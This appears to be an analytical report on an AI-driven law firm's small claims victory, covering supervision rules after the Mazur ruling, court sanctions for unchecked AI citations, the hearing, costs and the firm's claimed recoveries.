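The ruling still worried some lawyers. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) warned that a lawyer's liberty might be at stake and advised firms to record their supervision arrangements fully. Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* (2026) reported that the court amended its judgment later in April to clarify that firms do not risk committing a crime merely by supervising such staff badly. Coupland's *Mazur* (2026) reported that nobody would appeal further, so the decision stands.

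The SRA then rewrote its supervision guidance, which grew from nine pages to 24 (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*). In the guidance, the SRA tells firms to match supervision to risk. The SRA said that supervising solicitors might in some cases need to be aware of every file (Taddia, 2026, *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur*).

Garfield issued Taquidir's claim in November 2025, while the High Court's stricter ruling was still in force. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling before her hearing in May.

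### Whether Mazur applies to software

In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal explained when an "unauthorised person" may do litigation tasks for a lawyer. Software is not a person in law, so the judgment does not directly answer this question.

The simplest view is that software is a tool, like a word processor. If so, Young or his firm conducted Taquidir's litigation with Garfield's help, and there was no delegation to which *Mazur* could apply. This fits the wording of the 2007 Act, which allows punishment of a person or a company but not a program.

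Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee, thinks this view may be too simple. Writing in the Law Gazette in May 2026, he described a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing, with "only nominal review" by a lawyer. He asked whether that lawyer would be conducting the litigation or "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere". The Act does not specify when a tool begins, in effect, to run the case.

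Garfield does several of the things on Datoo's list, but the client chooses and approves each step, so Garfield does not control the case alone. It is still unclear how closely a solicitor is involved.

On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, if carrying on litigation means directing, controlling and being responsible for it, a solicitor who has accepted only the responsibility may not have done enough. Young could answer that he exercised control by designing the rules that restrict the software, and that the court accepted sampling for routine work. That answer is convincing for an ordinary unpaid invoice but weaker for a contested claim about an oral agreement, which is hard to call routine.

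The Law Society asked the SRA to explain how *Mazur* applied to AI even before the appeal, according to CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*. The New Law Journal reported that the SRA's new guidance in June covered the supervision of AI. But in November, Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) argued that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator had provided a practical way to assess whether a lawyer was supervising AI-assisted work effectively.

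### Court rulings on unchecked AI material

English courts have been much clearer about what happens when lawyers fail to check AI's work. In *Ayinde*, the 2025 case in which Dame Victoria Sharp gave her warning, the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against reliable sources. CMS explained that the duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, such as a trainee's. Law firm leaders must take practical steps to make sure everyone providing legal services understands these duties.

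According to Slaughter and May, an immigration tribunal warned in *Munir* that lawyers who fail to supervise the use of AI properly are likely to be referred to the SRA. Most early cases had involved individuals who used AI without much oversight, but *Cork v Smith*, the Pinsent Masons case, showed that large firms could have the same problem. Mason wrote in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that the judgment alarmed many law firm leaders.

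Lower courts have applied similar standards to smaller cases. In October 2025 a county court judge in Birmingham ordered a payment for wasted costs after a witness statement written with AI cited invented cases. According to CMS, the judge blamed a failure to check the output and a lack of supervision, and did not object to the AI feature itself.

In April 2026, Judge Grimshaw referred two solicitors to the SRA over an attempted appeal in a small claim about the return of goods. Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026) reported that a paralegal had used AI to do the research and a solicitor had signed a statement of truth without checking the documents. A director of the firm then filed a bundle containing an argument she said she had not reviewed. The cases were real, but they were cited incorrectly and did not support the points made. The other side's barrister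 found the errors.

These decisions make it risky for a solicitor to rely on formal responsibility alone. The SRA's August 2026 warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, repeats that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence for putting false citations before a court.

Most of the rulings concern legal citations, however, and Garfield does not propose case law. The ban on proposing case law would not prevent every citation error. In *Cork v Smith*, according to Owens, the material twice misquoted legislation. But Garfield is more likely to make factual mistakes, which checking a legal database would not find. To find them, a supervisor would have to compare the draft with the client's messages and documents.

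### Reading every document or a sample

Young defended sampling to The Geek in Review, saying that checking everything would not be realistic in the long term. He thought the firm could measure the accuracy of small claims documents mathematically once it had enough data, because they vary so little. Sampling would also keep the service cheap, since a solicitor's time could easily cost more than the price of a short letter.

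Rafael Patron, who leads the scientific committee of an Italian association of AI professionals, argued in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) that an attempt to re-examine everything would "collapse under its own weight". He recommended sorting tasks by how much harm an error could do. A supervisor could treat a covering letter like any junior's draft, but would need to test the reasoning in advice that determines whether a client sues.

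The main objection to random sampling is that it misses most individual mistakes. Suppose Garfield produces 1,000 documents and 20 contain a serious error. A solicitor who reads 100 of the documents at random should expect to find two of the errors, and the other 18 would go out uncorrected. The sample also has about a 12 per cent chance of containing none of the errors, which could make the system look perfect.

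Sampling catches repeated errors much better than one-off errors. If a faulty template puts the wrong interest rate in every letter, the solicitor will see it in the first letter of the sample. The solicitor will probably miss a one-off error, such as a misunderstood message from one witness. That may be acceptable for the firm's average quality, but it doesn't help the client with the bad document.

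Datoo wrote in the Law Gazette that lawyers must verify AI's work as well as supervise it, and that they cannot safely approve work they have no time to question. CMS went further and advised firms not to file any document without review by an authorised person.

Patron replies that a lawyer can read a document without testing it. In a junior lawyer's draft, a hedged sentence or thin paragraph often shows where the writer was unsure. AI drafts tend to look finished, so the reader may accept a confident conclusion without asking how the software reached it. A solicitor who skims 50 polished letters in an afternoon may catch fewer serious errors than one who studies five difficult ones alongside the client's evidence.

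Risk-based review, which Young said he planned to adopt, is a reasonable compromise. If his figure of 2 to 5 per cent for defended cases applied to all 600 claims on Garfield, only 12 to 30 would be defended. The number could be lower, because many debtors pay before court proceedings begin. A solicitor could read those cases in full and sample the rest.

This approach has a gap because a claim becomes a defended case only after the defendant has received the particulars. In Taquidir's case, the particulars had to set out an oral agreement, and she could not easily change her account later. A solicitor who waited for the defence would have read the particulars too late to prevent a mistake in them. Garfield could reduce this risk by sending a claim to a solicitor as soon as the client says there is no written contract.

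## The hearing and the barrister's part

Garfield's service does not cover the hearing itself. Taquidir could have presented her own case to the judge, but she chose to have a barrister, Dominic Li, who was in his first year of full practice. The business also had a barrister, and the hearing was unusually long for a small claim.

### How Taquidir chose her barrister

Young told Legal Futures that after Taquidir decided not to represent herself, he asked the clerks at One Essex Court, who manage the barristers' work, for the names of some juniors. He knew the chambers from his years as a City litigator. Taquidir picked Li from the list, and Garfield then instructed (formally engaged) him for the hearing. Some reports suggest instead that the software found the barrister itself. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote that the AI "hired a human barrister for trial".

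Young's contacts therefore helped her. A freelancer suing alone would probably not know which clerks to ring, and might not think to approach a leading commercial chambers about a £7,000 debt. Garfield has not said whether every client who reaches trial gets a similar introduction.

Li had impressive qualifications but little experience. One Essex Court (2025) announced that he would become a tenant, a permanent member of chambers, from 1 October 2025, after completing his training year. The hearing took place seven and a half months after that date. His Legal 500 profile, which his chambers supplied, lists double firsts in history at Oxford and law at Cambridge, and a distinction in the BCL.

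Small cases give new barristers a chance to practise. Young told Legal Futures that three hours in front of a judge was "incredibly useful" for a junior. This may partly explain why a member of such a chambers took the case, whatever his fee.

### Who may speak at a small claims hearing

The rules on speaking in court are looser for small claims than for most other cases. Under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction, a party may present their own case or have a lawyer or a "lay representative" do it. A lay representative is anyone who is not a lawyer, such as a friend or an adviser. The client must attend the hearing, and a lay representative has no right to speak after judgment or on an appeal from the district judge. The judge also has discretion to hear anybody.

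Most people bringing or defending a small claim represent themselves or have free support, according to a guide by the Judiciary of England and Wales.

A January 2026 county court judgment shows how seriously a judge may take the remaining limits. In *Vehicle Control Services Limited v Stephen Langley*, District Judge Pratt (2026) had to decide whether an unqualified advocate could speak for a parking company. The advocate, Mr Boaten, was an agency contractor who had done nothing in the case except receive his instructions and attend the hearing. Nobody from the company came with him.

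Pratt held that Mr Boaten had no right to be heard, as he could not be a lay representative without the client there. Mr Boaten also fell outside the exemption for people who help a solicitor to run a case, because he had not helped to run this one and the company's solicitors did not supervise him. Pratt added that qualified advocates must follow professional codes, which regulators can enforce and which forbid them, for example, to mislead the court.

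Garfield's software could not use any of these routes. It was not a party or a legal person, so it could not be a lawyer or a lay representative. The concern about enforceable duties applies even more strongly to the software than to Mr Boaten, because no regulator can discipline a program. As a solicitor, Young could apparently have argued the case himself. Garfield could also have sent an unqualified employee, as long as Taquidir attended.

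The rules do not stop a person from reading out words that software has written. If Taquidir had represented herself, she could have asked Garfield or a general chatbot to draft her opening speech and a list of questions. She would still have needed to respond to unexpected answers from witnesses.

Jerome Dewald, a New York litigant without a lawyer, tried to go further in 2025 by having an AI-generated avatar present his argument. He thought it would avoid his usual mumbling and stumbling. Fortune (2025) reported that he had applied for permission to play a prerecorded video, but a judge had it shut off when she learned what it was. "I don't appreciate being misled," she told him, and he continued in person. The episode does not bind English judges, but it shows that a court may object to the lack of warning as well as to the technology.

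Garfield said human lawyers remained "firmly in control" of oral advocacy, according to The Independent's *AI lawyer wins UK court case in historic first* (2026). The company has not asked for its software to address a judge.

### Whether Taquidir attended

Taquidir almost certainly attended and gave evidence, although neither her barrister's chambers nor the main news reports say so directly.

Li's presence at the hearing does not prove that the claimant was there. The Ministry of Justice's rules let a court strike out a small claim if the claimant neither attends nor gives at least seven days' notice of their absence. But in *Owen v Black Horse* (2023), the Court of Appeal decided that a claimant whose lawyer attends counts as attending. Legal Futures' *Court “wrong” to strike out small claim where party was absent* reported that a judge had struck out the claim because only the claimant's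 lawyer was there.

Taquidir could therefore have missed the hearing without automatically losing, but doing so would have been a serious risk. Her case rested on a conversation with someone whose account differed from hers. If she had been absent, the business's barrister could not have questioned her, and the judge would have had good reason to give her written statement less weight. Her complete success makes it more likely that the judge heard her answer questions.

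### Three hours and seven witnesses

Both sides had barristers at the hearing on 14 May 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, the business's law firm represented it at every stage, including the trial. ThePrint's *AI firm beats human lawyers to win £7,000 case in UK court* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported seven witnesses. If Taquidir's four witness statements came from four different people, the business had the other three.

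If the barristers' speeches and other business took 40 minutes of the three hours, the seven witnesses would have had an average of 20 minutes each. The average would be higher if some of them gave only written evidence. Young called the cross-examination "extensive", which may be fair for a small claim, but Li probably had to choose a few points to put to each of the business's witnesses.

The Ministry of Justice's practice direction gave the judge a lot of control over the questioning. She could question witnesses herself before letting anyone else do so. She could also hold back all cross-examination until every witness had given their main evidence, or limit it to a fixed time or a single issue. She did not have to take evidence on oath. How she used these powers is not public, so it is unclear how much of the questioning she did and how much the barristers did.

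One Essex Court said the parties "advanced conflicting accounts of what had been agreed" in the bar, but did not describe either account in detail, so it is unclear whether the business said that nobody had offered Taquidir work, that the offer was for less money, or that it was conditional.

In the LinkedIn post that Bar and Bench quoted, Young said small claims hearings usually last one hour but gave no source. A three-hour hearing is still well within what the track allows. Courts do not usually give a small claim more than a day, according to CPAG's *The tracks*, a guide for debt advisers.

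The use of barristers and the delayed decision were more unusual than the hearing's length. Most people on the small claims track do not pay for a lawyer, but here both sides had a barrister. Judges normally give their reasons orally at the end of a small claims hearing, but this judge reserved her decision. She may have wanted time to compare the witnesses' accounts, or the court may have run out of time. The case was probably harder than an ordinary unpaid invoice, though it was still a dispute about one agreement and a modest sum.

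### The judgment and the possibility of an appeal

The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum she had claimed and dismissed the counterclaim. Each side had to show that its own claim was more likely than not to be true. If the judge had been unable to choose between the two accounts, both the claim and the counterclaim should have failed, so the award suggests that the judge found Taquidir's account more likely.

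The judge must therefore have been persuaded that the business owed Taquidir the money. To award all of it, she almost certainly had to accept that there was an agreement and that Taquidir was right about what the business had to pay under it. Her dismissal of the counterclaim is less informative, because she may have rejected the business's account or just found its evidence too weak.

On 25 June 2026, three days after Garfield announced the win, Slaughter and May found no public indication that the business intended to appeal. The business may still have had time, since a party normally has 21 days from the decision to ask for permission to appeal. The judge gave her decision by 22 June, so the normal deadline could have been as late as 13 July. An application after 25 June could have gone unreported, since small claims appeals rarely attract attention.

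An appeal would not have been worth the money. The Ministry of Justice's rules also limit the recovery of legal costs in appeals from small claims, so the business would probably have had to pay its lawyers again even if it won. Appeal judges are also reluctant to overturn a decision about which witnesses to believe, because only the trial judge saw them give evidence.

### Li's view of the papers and the advocacy

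Li is best placed to compare the two contributions because he worked from Garfield's documents and then argued the case. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Independent, he said the statements of case, witness statements and bundle gave him "a solid foundation" for questioning the witnesses and summing up, but that nobody could have won the case on paper. He thought AI could now do the laborious preparation competently and much more cheaply, while the advocacy that wins a contested trial was "still done by a human on their feet in court".

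Li's praise for the papers is credible but limited. He told reporters they were "more than sufficient", which means they were good enough for a small claim but doesn't compare them with a solicitor's work. Young told Legal Futures that Li was "pleasantly surprised" by their quality, but this description is second-hand and suggests that Li may not have expected much.

Li earns his living from advocacy, so he had an interest in stressing its value. He had less reason to flatter the software, although barristers depend on the firms that send them work, and Garfield had just sent him a case that made the national news. He could judge whether Garfield's documents were usable, but not whether another firm's would have been better, because he had no other set of papers for the same dispute.

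His remark about winning on paper fits the dispute. A judge can often decide a claim for an unpaid invoice from the contract, invoice and bank records. Here the parties disagreed about a conversation, so the obvious way to test their accounts was to question the people who were there.

The earlier invented example of the consultant and Ms Cole shows how a barrister can use the papers to question a witness. Suppose Ms Cole tells the court that she never agreed to pay the consultant £2,500 a month. The consultant's barrister turns to page 41 of the bundle, a bank statement showing a £2,500 payment from the company in April, and asks what the payment was for. Ms Cole says it was for a single project. The barrister then turns to page 42, which shows the same payment in May, and asks whether that was for a single project too.

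The barrister would have had nothing to put to Ms Cole if the software had left the bank statements out of the bundle. Without the barrister's questions, her version of events might have stood. A careful judge could have noticed the payments and asked about them herself, in which case the consultant might have won without a barrister. The bundle and the questioning were each useful mainly because of the other, so it would make little sense to assign each a percentage of the win.

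The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Proposed amendment to CPR Part 27 and Practice Direction 27A* (2026) would let a judge decide a small claim entirely on paper without every party's consent. A party could object up to seven days before the decision date, and the judge would then have to reconsider whether the case was suitable. The proposal followed a pilot in six court centres from June 2022 to October 2025. The consultation closed on 31 July 2026.

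A dispute about an oral agreement would be a poor candidate for this procedure, because nobody could cross-examine the witnesses.

### The judge's silence about Garfield

Young took the judge's silence about Garfield as a compliment because, he told Legal Futures, the papers became part of the proceedings "with no comment" even though the other side's lawyers and the judge had scrutinised them.

He is right that the judge's silence is some evidence. In *Godwin*, the case about the two brothers, the judge criticised the use of ChatGPT and gave the affected statements less weight. Judges were also publicly criticising lawyers over unchecked AI work at the time of Taquidir's hearing, so a judge who saw an AI firm's name on the papers had reason to be alert. If she had found an invented payment or a witness who did not recognise their own statement, she might well have mentioned it.

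But a judge would probably stay silent about mediocre papers as well as good ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges commented on the drafting in 5 per cent of cases with good papers, 10 per cent with mediocre papers and 60 per cent with seriously defective papers. Someone who first thought the three kinds equally likely would revise the chances as follows after learning that the judge made no comment.

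| Quality of the papers | Chance before | Chance that the judge stays silent | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33% | 95% | 42% |
| Mediocre | 33% | 90% | 40% |
| Seriously defective | 33% | 40% | 18% |

On these figures, serious defects are much less likely given the silence, but the silence barely helps to tell good papers from mediocre ones. That is useful to Garfield, because a new service first has to show that it does not damage its clients' cases. It is not enough to support Young's reading of the silence as a "true compliment".

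The silence is also weaker evidence than it would be in a case full of legal citations. Garfield's most likely errors, such as a slightly wrong date or wording that makes a witness sound too certain, are harder for a judge to notice than an invented authority and easier to blame on the witness.

The opposing barrister's reaction would be better evidence, because that barrister was there to find weaknesses in Taquidir's case and could have asked each witness who wrote their statement and what they had originally said. Young's remark implies that the other side didn't complain about the papers, but its lawyers have not given their own account.

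### Separating the facts from the papers and the advocacy

Taquidir's £7,000 award is consistent with several explanations. Her case may have been strong enough to win with only her own handwritten notes. A document in the bundle, or a damaging answer that one of the business's witnesses gave to Li, may have decided an evenly balanced case. The business's case may also have been weak or badly presented.

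Garfield's other cases cannot yet show how much difference a barrister makes. Bar and Bench reported that most of Garfield's claims had settled before trial, and that this was the first to test the platform at a contested trial against traditional lawyers. Even with 50 such trials, a simple win rate could mislead. Clients might drop their weaker claims before the hearing, and those facing the toughest opponents might be the most likely to hire a barrister, which could make barristers look less effective than they were.

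A better test would use mock hearings. Researchers could take 100 old small claims, some strong and some weak, and have Garfield and a solicitor separately prepare each one from the same client's documents and recollections. For each set of papers, they could hold one hearing with a barrister speaking for the claimant and another with the claimant speaking alone. Each claim would then have four hearings, before different judges who did not know who had prepared the papers. The defendant would have a barrister every time.

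The results might look like these invented figures.

| Papers prepared by | Claimant's wins with a barrister | Claimant's wins when speaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Garfield | 70 out of 100 | 52 out of 100 |
| A solicitor | 72 out of 100 | 55 out of 100 |

Here, having a barrister adds 17 or 18 wins, while having a solicitor prepare the papers adds only two or three. Such a result would support both Garfield's claim that its drafting is good enough and the sceptics' claim that the barrister matters more. A different result could show that good papers matter most to people who speak for themselves, because they have no advocate to make up for a badly organised bundle.

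The researchers could also follow each claim through its four hearings to see how much the facts mattered. A claim that won all four was probably strong enough to win despite ordinary differences in drafting and advocacy, while one that won only with a barrister would be much closer to the sceptics' view of Taquidir's case.

Four hundred mock hearings would be expensive, but a smaller study could still detect large differences. Reading a transcript of the Wandsworth hearing would be cheaper. Courts record small claims hearings held at court, and a party can buy a transcript under the Ministry of Justice's practice direction. If Taquidir or the business published it with the judge's reasons, readers could see which documents she relied on, which answers hurt the business's case and whether Li's questions prompted those answers.

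## What the claim cost and what the firm's record shows

Taquidir paid Garfield about £400 in fees, according to PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*. Court fees were about twice that. Li's fee and who paid it are not public, so the full cost can't be calculated from public information.

### What the £400 covered

In *She skipped the lawyer, used AI, and won her case. Now what?*, Sellers (2026) described the £400 as Taquidir's "total legal bill". Foot Anstey linked it only to the early letters and issuing the claim. The Lawyer Portal said that £400 "plus disbursements" was the price of all Garfield's preparation, up to and including the trial bundle. Disbursements are payments a law firm makes to others on the client's behalf.

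The Lawyer Portal's version fits Garfield's advertised prices best. On Xero, the firm lists a polite reminder at £2 and a letter before claim at £7.50, both before VAT, and PYMNTS reported that claim forms start at £50. A letter and a claim form at those prices would cost £57.50, leaving most of the £400 for later work. But £50 is only the starting price, and nobody has published an itemised bill.

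The £400 cannot include the court's fees, because the fee to issue a claim of this size is higher than that on its own.

### The court's fees

*Civil court fees (EX50)* (2025), the official fee list, sets the fees for a £7,000 claim at £455 to issue it and £346 for the hearing, a total of £801. The Lawyer Portal's figure of £345 for the hearing was £1 too low. The claimant pays both fees in advance. People on low incomes can apply for a reduction, but it is not known whether Taquidir did.

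These fees have not changed since she sued. Many court fees rose on 13 July 2026, but Gold reported in *Civil way* (2026) that the increases did not affect the fees for starting a money claim or for a trial.

The issue fee depends on the debt plus interest. A claim for exactly £5,000 would have cost £205 to issue, so if interest explains the rise to £7,000, it also added £250 to the fee. The business also had to pay a fee, which would have been £80 for a £1,500 counterclaim.

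### What a winner gets back

Under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, the winner of a small claim generally gets back only court fees, a small fixed sum and some expenses, unless the other side behaved unreasonably. The Lawyer Portal's statement that a losing defendant can be made to pay the claimant's legal costs is therefore misleading about small claims. Taquidir could expect to get her £801 back, but not Garfield's £400 or a barrister's fee. Losing does not make a defendant's behaviour unreasonable, and none of the reports mentions an order for extra costs.

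Two months after her hearing, the Court of Appeal confirmed how narrow the exception is. Steven Orton had dropped a £2,750 claim against Barclays twelve days before trial. He would have needed a barrister, whose fee would have used up nearly all the money and which he could not have recovered even if he won. A district judge found the withdrawal unreasonable and ordered him to pay the bank £2,132.88, the Law Gazette reported. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2026). Lady Justice Cockerill reasoned that a claimant should not be worse off for sensibly giving up than for fighting on and losing.

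Garfield's Xero listing also describes its fees as "recoverable if you win" and links this to the legislation on late commercial payments. That legislation can give a business creditor compensation as well as interest, which might well cover a £7.50 letter. The listing does not explain how a client could recover £400 spent on a defended claim.

### The barrister's fee

Some readers doubted that £400 could have covered everything. One Legal Cheek commenter called it "a pretty low brief fee". A brief fee is the barrister's charge for preparing for and attending a hearing.

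The words "plus disbursements" may mean that Taquidir paid Li's fee on top of the £400, because law firms usually treat a barrister's fee as a disbursement. Tees Law's *Pricing* page, for example, lists it as one in employment cases. But The Lawyer Portal gave only court fees as examples, and Garfield may have paid Li instead, or Li may have charged nothing.

The table shows how much difference his fee could make. The fees are assumptions, with the highest based loosely on Orton's case. A win would bring in £7,000 plus the £801 in court fees, or £7,801. Dividing the total spent by £7,801 gives the chance of winning at which a claimant would expect to break even.

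| Assumed barrister's fee | Total spent | Left after a win | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1,201 | £6,600 | 15% |
| £300 | £1,501 | £6,300 | 19% |
| £1,000 | £2,201 | £5,600 | 28% |
| £2,500 | £3,701 | £4,100 | 47% |

These figures leave out the counterclaim, any VAT on the £400, Taquidir's own time and the risk that the business would not pay. Even so, her claim was worth bringing at any of these prices if she had a better than even chance of winning. For a £2,000 debt, paying £1,000 for a barrister could easily make the hearing not worth the expense, however cheap the paperwork.

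### Compared with a solicitor, or with no help

Conventional firms publish fixed prices mostly for undisputed debts. For an unpaid invoice of between £5,001 and £10,000, Tees Law charges £1,250 plus VAT. Max Engel's *Court Claims* page lists £2,000 plus VAT. Both prices cover a letter, the claim and a default judgment, but not court fees. If the debtor defends the claim, both firms may charge by the hour.

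The Lawyer Portal said a solicitor would charge about £2,500 for the claim form and particulars in a disputed case, but gave no source. That price would not include the witness statements or the bundle.

Tees Law charges £195 an hour plus VAT, or £234, for a solicitor's time on debt recovery. At that rate, a rough estimate for the whole job is £4,680, assuming the letters, the particulars, the answer to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle would take 20 hours.

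| Who prepares the case | Cost of preparation | Total with court fees | Total with a £1,000 barrister | Left after a win with that barrister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant alone | £0 | £801 | £1,801 | £6,000 |
| Garfield | £400 | £1,201 | £2,201 | £5,600 |
| A solicitor, 20 hours | £4,680 | £5,481 | £6,481 | £1,320 |

On these assumptions, Garfield's preparation costs less than a tenth of the solicitor's, in line with the "10× cheaper" in its Xero listing. The saving on the whole case is smaller, since with court fees and a barrister included, the Garfield client spends about a third as much as the solicitor's client.

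The solicitor's client would need an 83 per cent chance of winning to break even, so it is easy to see why Taquidir's friend warned her about the expense. If a quicker solicitor took 10 hours, the client would keep £3,660 after a win, but would have to risk more than £4,000 to get it.

Acting alone is the cheapest option, and using a general chatbot would add little to the cost. Garfield costs £400 more. For that, the client gets help with deadlines and drafting from an insured, regulated firm, but there is no published evidence that she also gets better papers.

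### More than 600 claims

When Garfield announced the win in June 2026, it said that users had started more than 600 claims and that it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 for them in just over a year. Legal Futures kept that wording, but the Law Gazette and PYMNTS shortened it to "recovered". The shorter version may overstate what users received, because a resolved claim may not have been paid in full. If a debtor settles a £5,000 claim for £3,000, the firm could count either figure towards the total.

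Dividing £500,000 by 600 gives an average of about £833 per claim started. This average is not a measure of what a typical client received, because the claims ranged from about £30 to £10,000 and a few large debts could account for much of the total. Taquidir's award alone would be about 1.4 per cent of the £500,000.

The average also hides how many claims succeeded. Here are two invented sets of results that both produce it:

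- Debtors pay 550 of the 600 claims, at an average of £909 each, and the other 50 are still open.
- Debtors pay 250 claims, at an average of £2,000 each. Another 150 are still open, clients have abandoned 100, the court has rejected 40, and 60 have ended in default judgments that the debtors have ignored.

The first would be an excellent record and the second a mixed one. Garfield's published totals fit both.

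Default judgments make recoveries especially hard to count, because a court order does not collect the money. If the debtor ignores the order, the creditor has to pay for enforcement. Sending bailiffs, for example, cost £94 at the time of Taquidir's hearing and has cost £96 since July, according to the government's list of fee changes, *Court and tribunal fees*. Taquidir could have had to pay this too. Several reports say she "recovered" £7,000, but lawyers also use that word for money that a court has awarded but the loser has not yet paid.

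Some debtors would have paid anyway. A customer who has forgotten an invoice may pay after any reminder, including a free email from the creditor. To measure Garfield's effect, someone would have to compare the invoices it chased with similar overdue invoices it did not chase.

Most of Garfield's cases reportedly settled before a ruling, so the totals mainly reflect letters and early negotiation. According to Legal IT Insider, a single £7.50 letter recovered about £7,000 for the transport consultancy Mayer Brown. Such a letter can work because the debtor has no defence and believes the creditor will sue, so its success is little evidence of how well Garfield handles a contested claim.

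No newer totals have appeared. The Lawyer Portal repeated the June figures in August and added that visits to Garfield's website had risen by more than 1,100 per cent since the ruling. By November, Garfield's Xero listing mentioned the trial victory but gave no number of claims, recoveries or further trials. The firm has never published the number of claims it has lost, so a success rate cannot be calculated from one victory in a contested trial.

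### Access to the courts

The case for cheap preparation is that many people now give up on money they are owed. In *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case*, O'Sullivan (2026) cited an estimate that late payers owe small and medium-sized businesses £70.4 billion, and research suggesting that about 85 per cent of freelancers have had a late or missed payment. These figures show that late payment is common, but many late invoices are eventually paid, so the figures do not measure how much of the money people abandon because lawyers are expensive.

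Young told the American Arbitration Association that the customers who failed to pay his brother-in-law expected a small business to give up, and were not usually insolvent or unhappy with the work. If he is right, the threat of a cheap claim could change debtors' behaviour without many cases reaching court. Sellers likewise thought slow payers' advantage was "eroding".

The way Garfield charges may matter as much as the total cost. Jenifer Swallow, a former chief executive of the industry body LawtechUK, told Legal IT Insider that pricing each document separately was "the most interesting thing in all of this". A client can buy one letter and see the result before deciding whether to spend more. A £7.50 letter about a £500 debt is worth sending if it raises the chance of payment by at least 1.5 percentage points.

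The same calculation applies to a creditor with a weak claim, which is the main worry about making claims so cheap. A business that thinks it has a one in ten chance of being right about a £500 debt also has little to lose by sending the letter. Garfield's users can now create claims in bulk, and the firm's checks on the facts depend heavily on what the creditor tells it. Court fees still discourage creditors from issuing weak claims, since issuing one for £500 costs £50, but not from sending letters.

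### Court queues and debtors without lawyers

Garfield has probably had little effect on the courts so far. If 5 per cent of its 600 claims were defended and each needed a three-hour hearing, the hearings would take 90 hours of judges' time. A hundred times as many claims would need 9,000 hours, unless more debtors settled first under threat of a claim. Nobody has measured whether Garfield is causing the rise in small claims that Foot Anstey predicted.

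Without Garfield, people might prepare more cases with ChatGPT rather than bring fewer claims. That worry helped Garfield win approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Tech Opens Potential for Affordable Legal Help*. If people would sue anyway, a service that rejects out-of-time claims and completes the forms properly could save the courts some work. But if Garfield mostly attracts people who would otherwise have written off the debt, it will add to the courts' workload, though some of the extra claims would be good ones that judges ought to hear.

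A rise in claims is a greater risk to debtors who have no lawyer. They may lose by default even with a good defence, and court fees can be added to what they owe. StepChange, a debt charity, lists fees from £35 on the smallest claims to £455 on one the size of Taquidir's. A sole trader who disputes a £600 invoice may decide that paying it is easier than preparing a defence and losing a day's work at a hearing.

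Taquidir, a freelancer, used Garfield's cheap preparation to sue a better-funded business that could afford a solicitor and a barrister. Garfield sells the same service to large companies, which can use it to pursue people with less money. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of case is more common unless the firm publishes figures on who its users sue and how many of those debtors respond.
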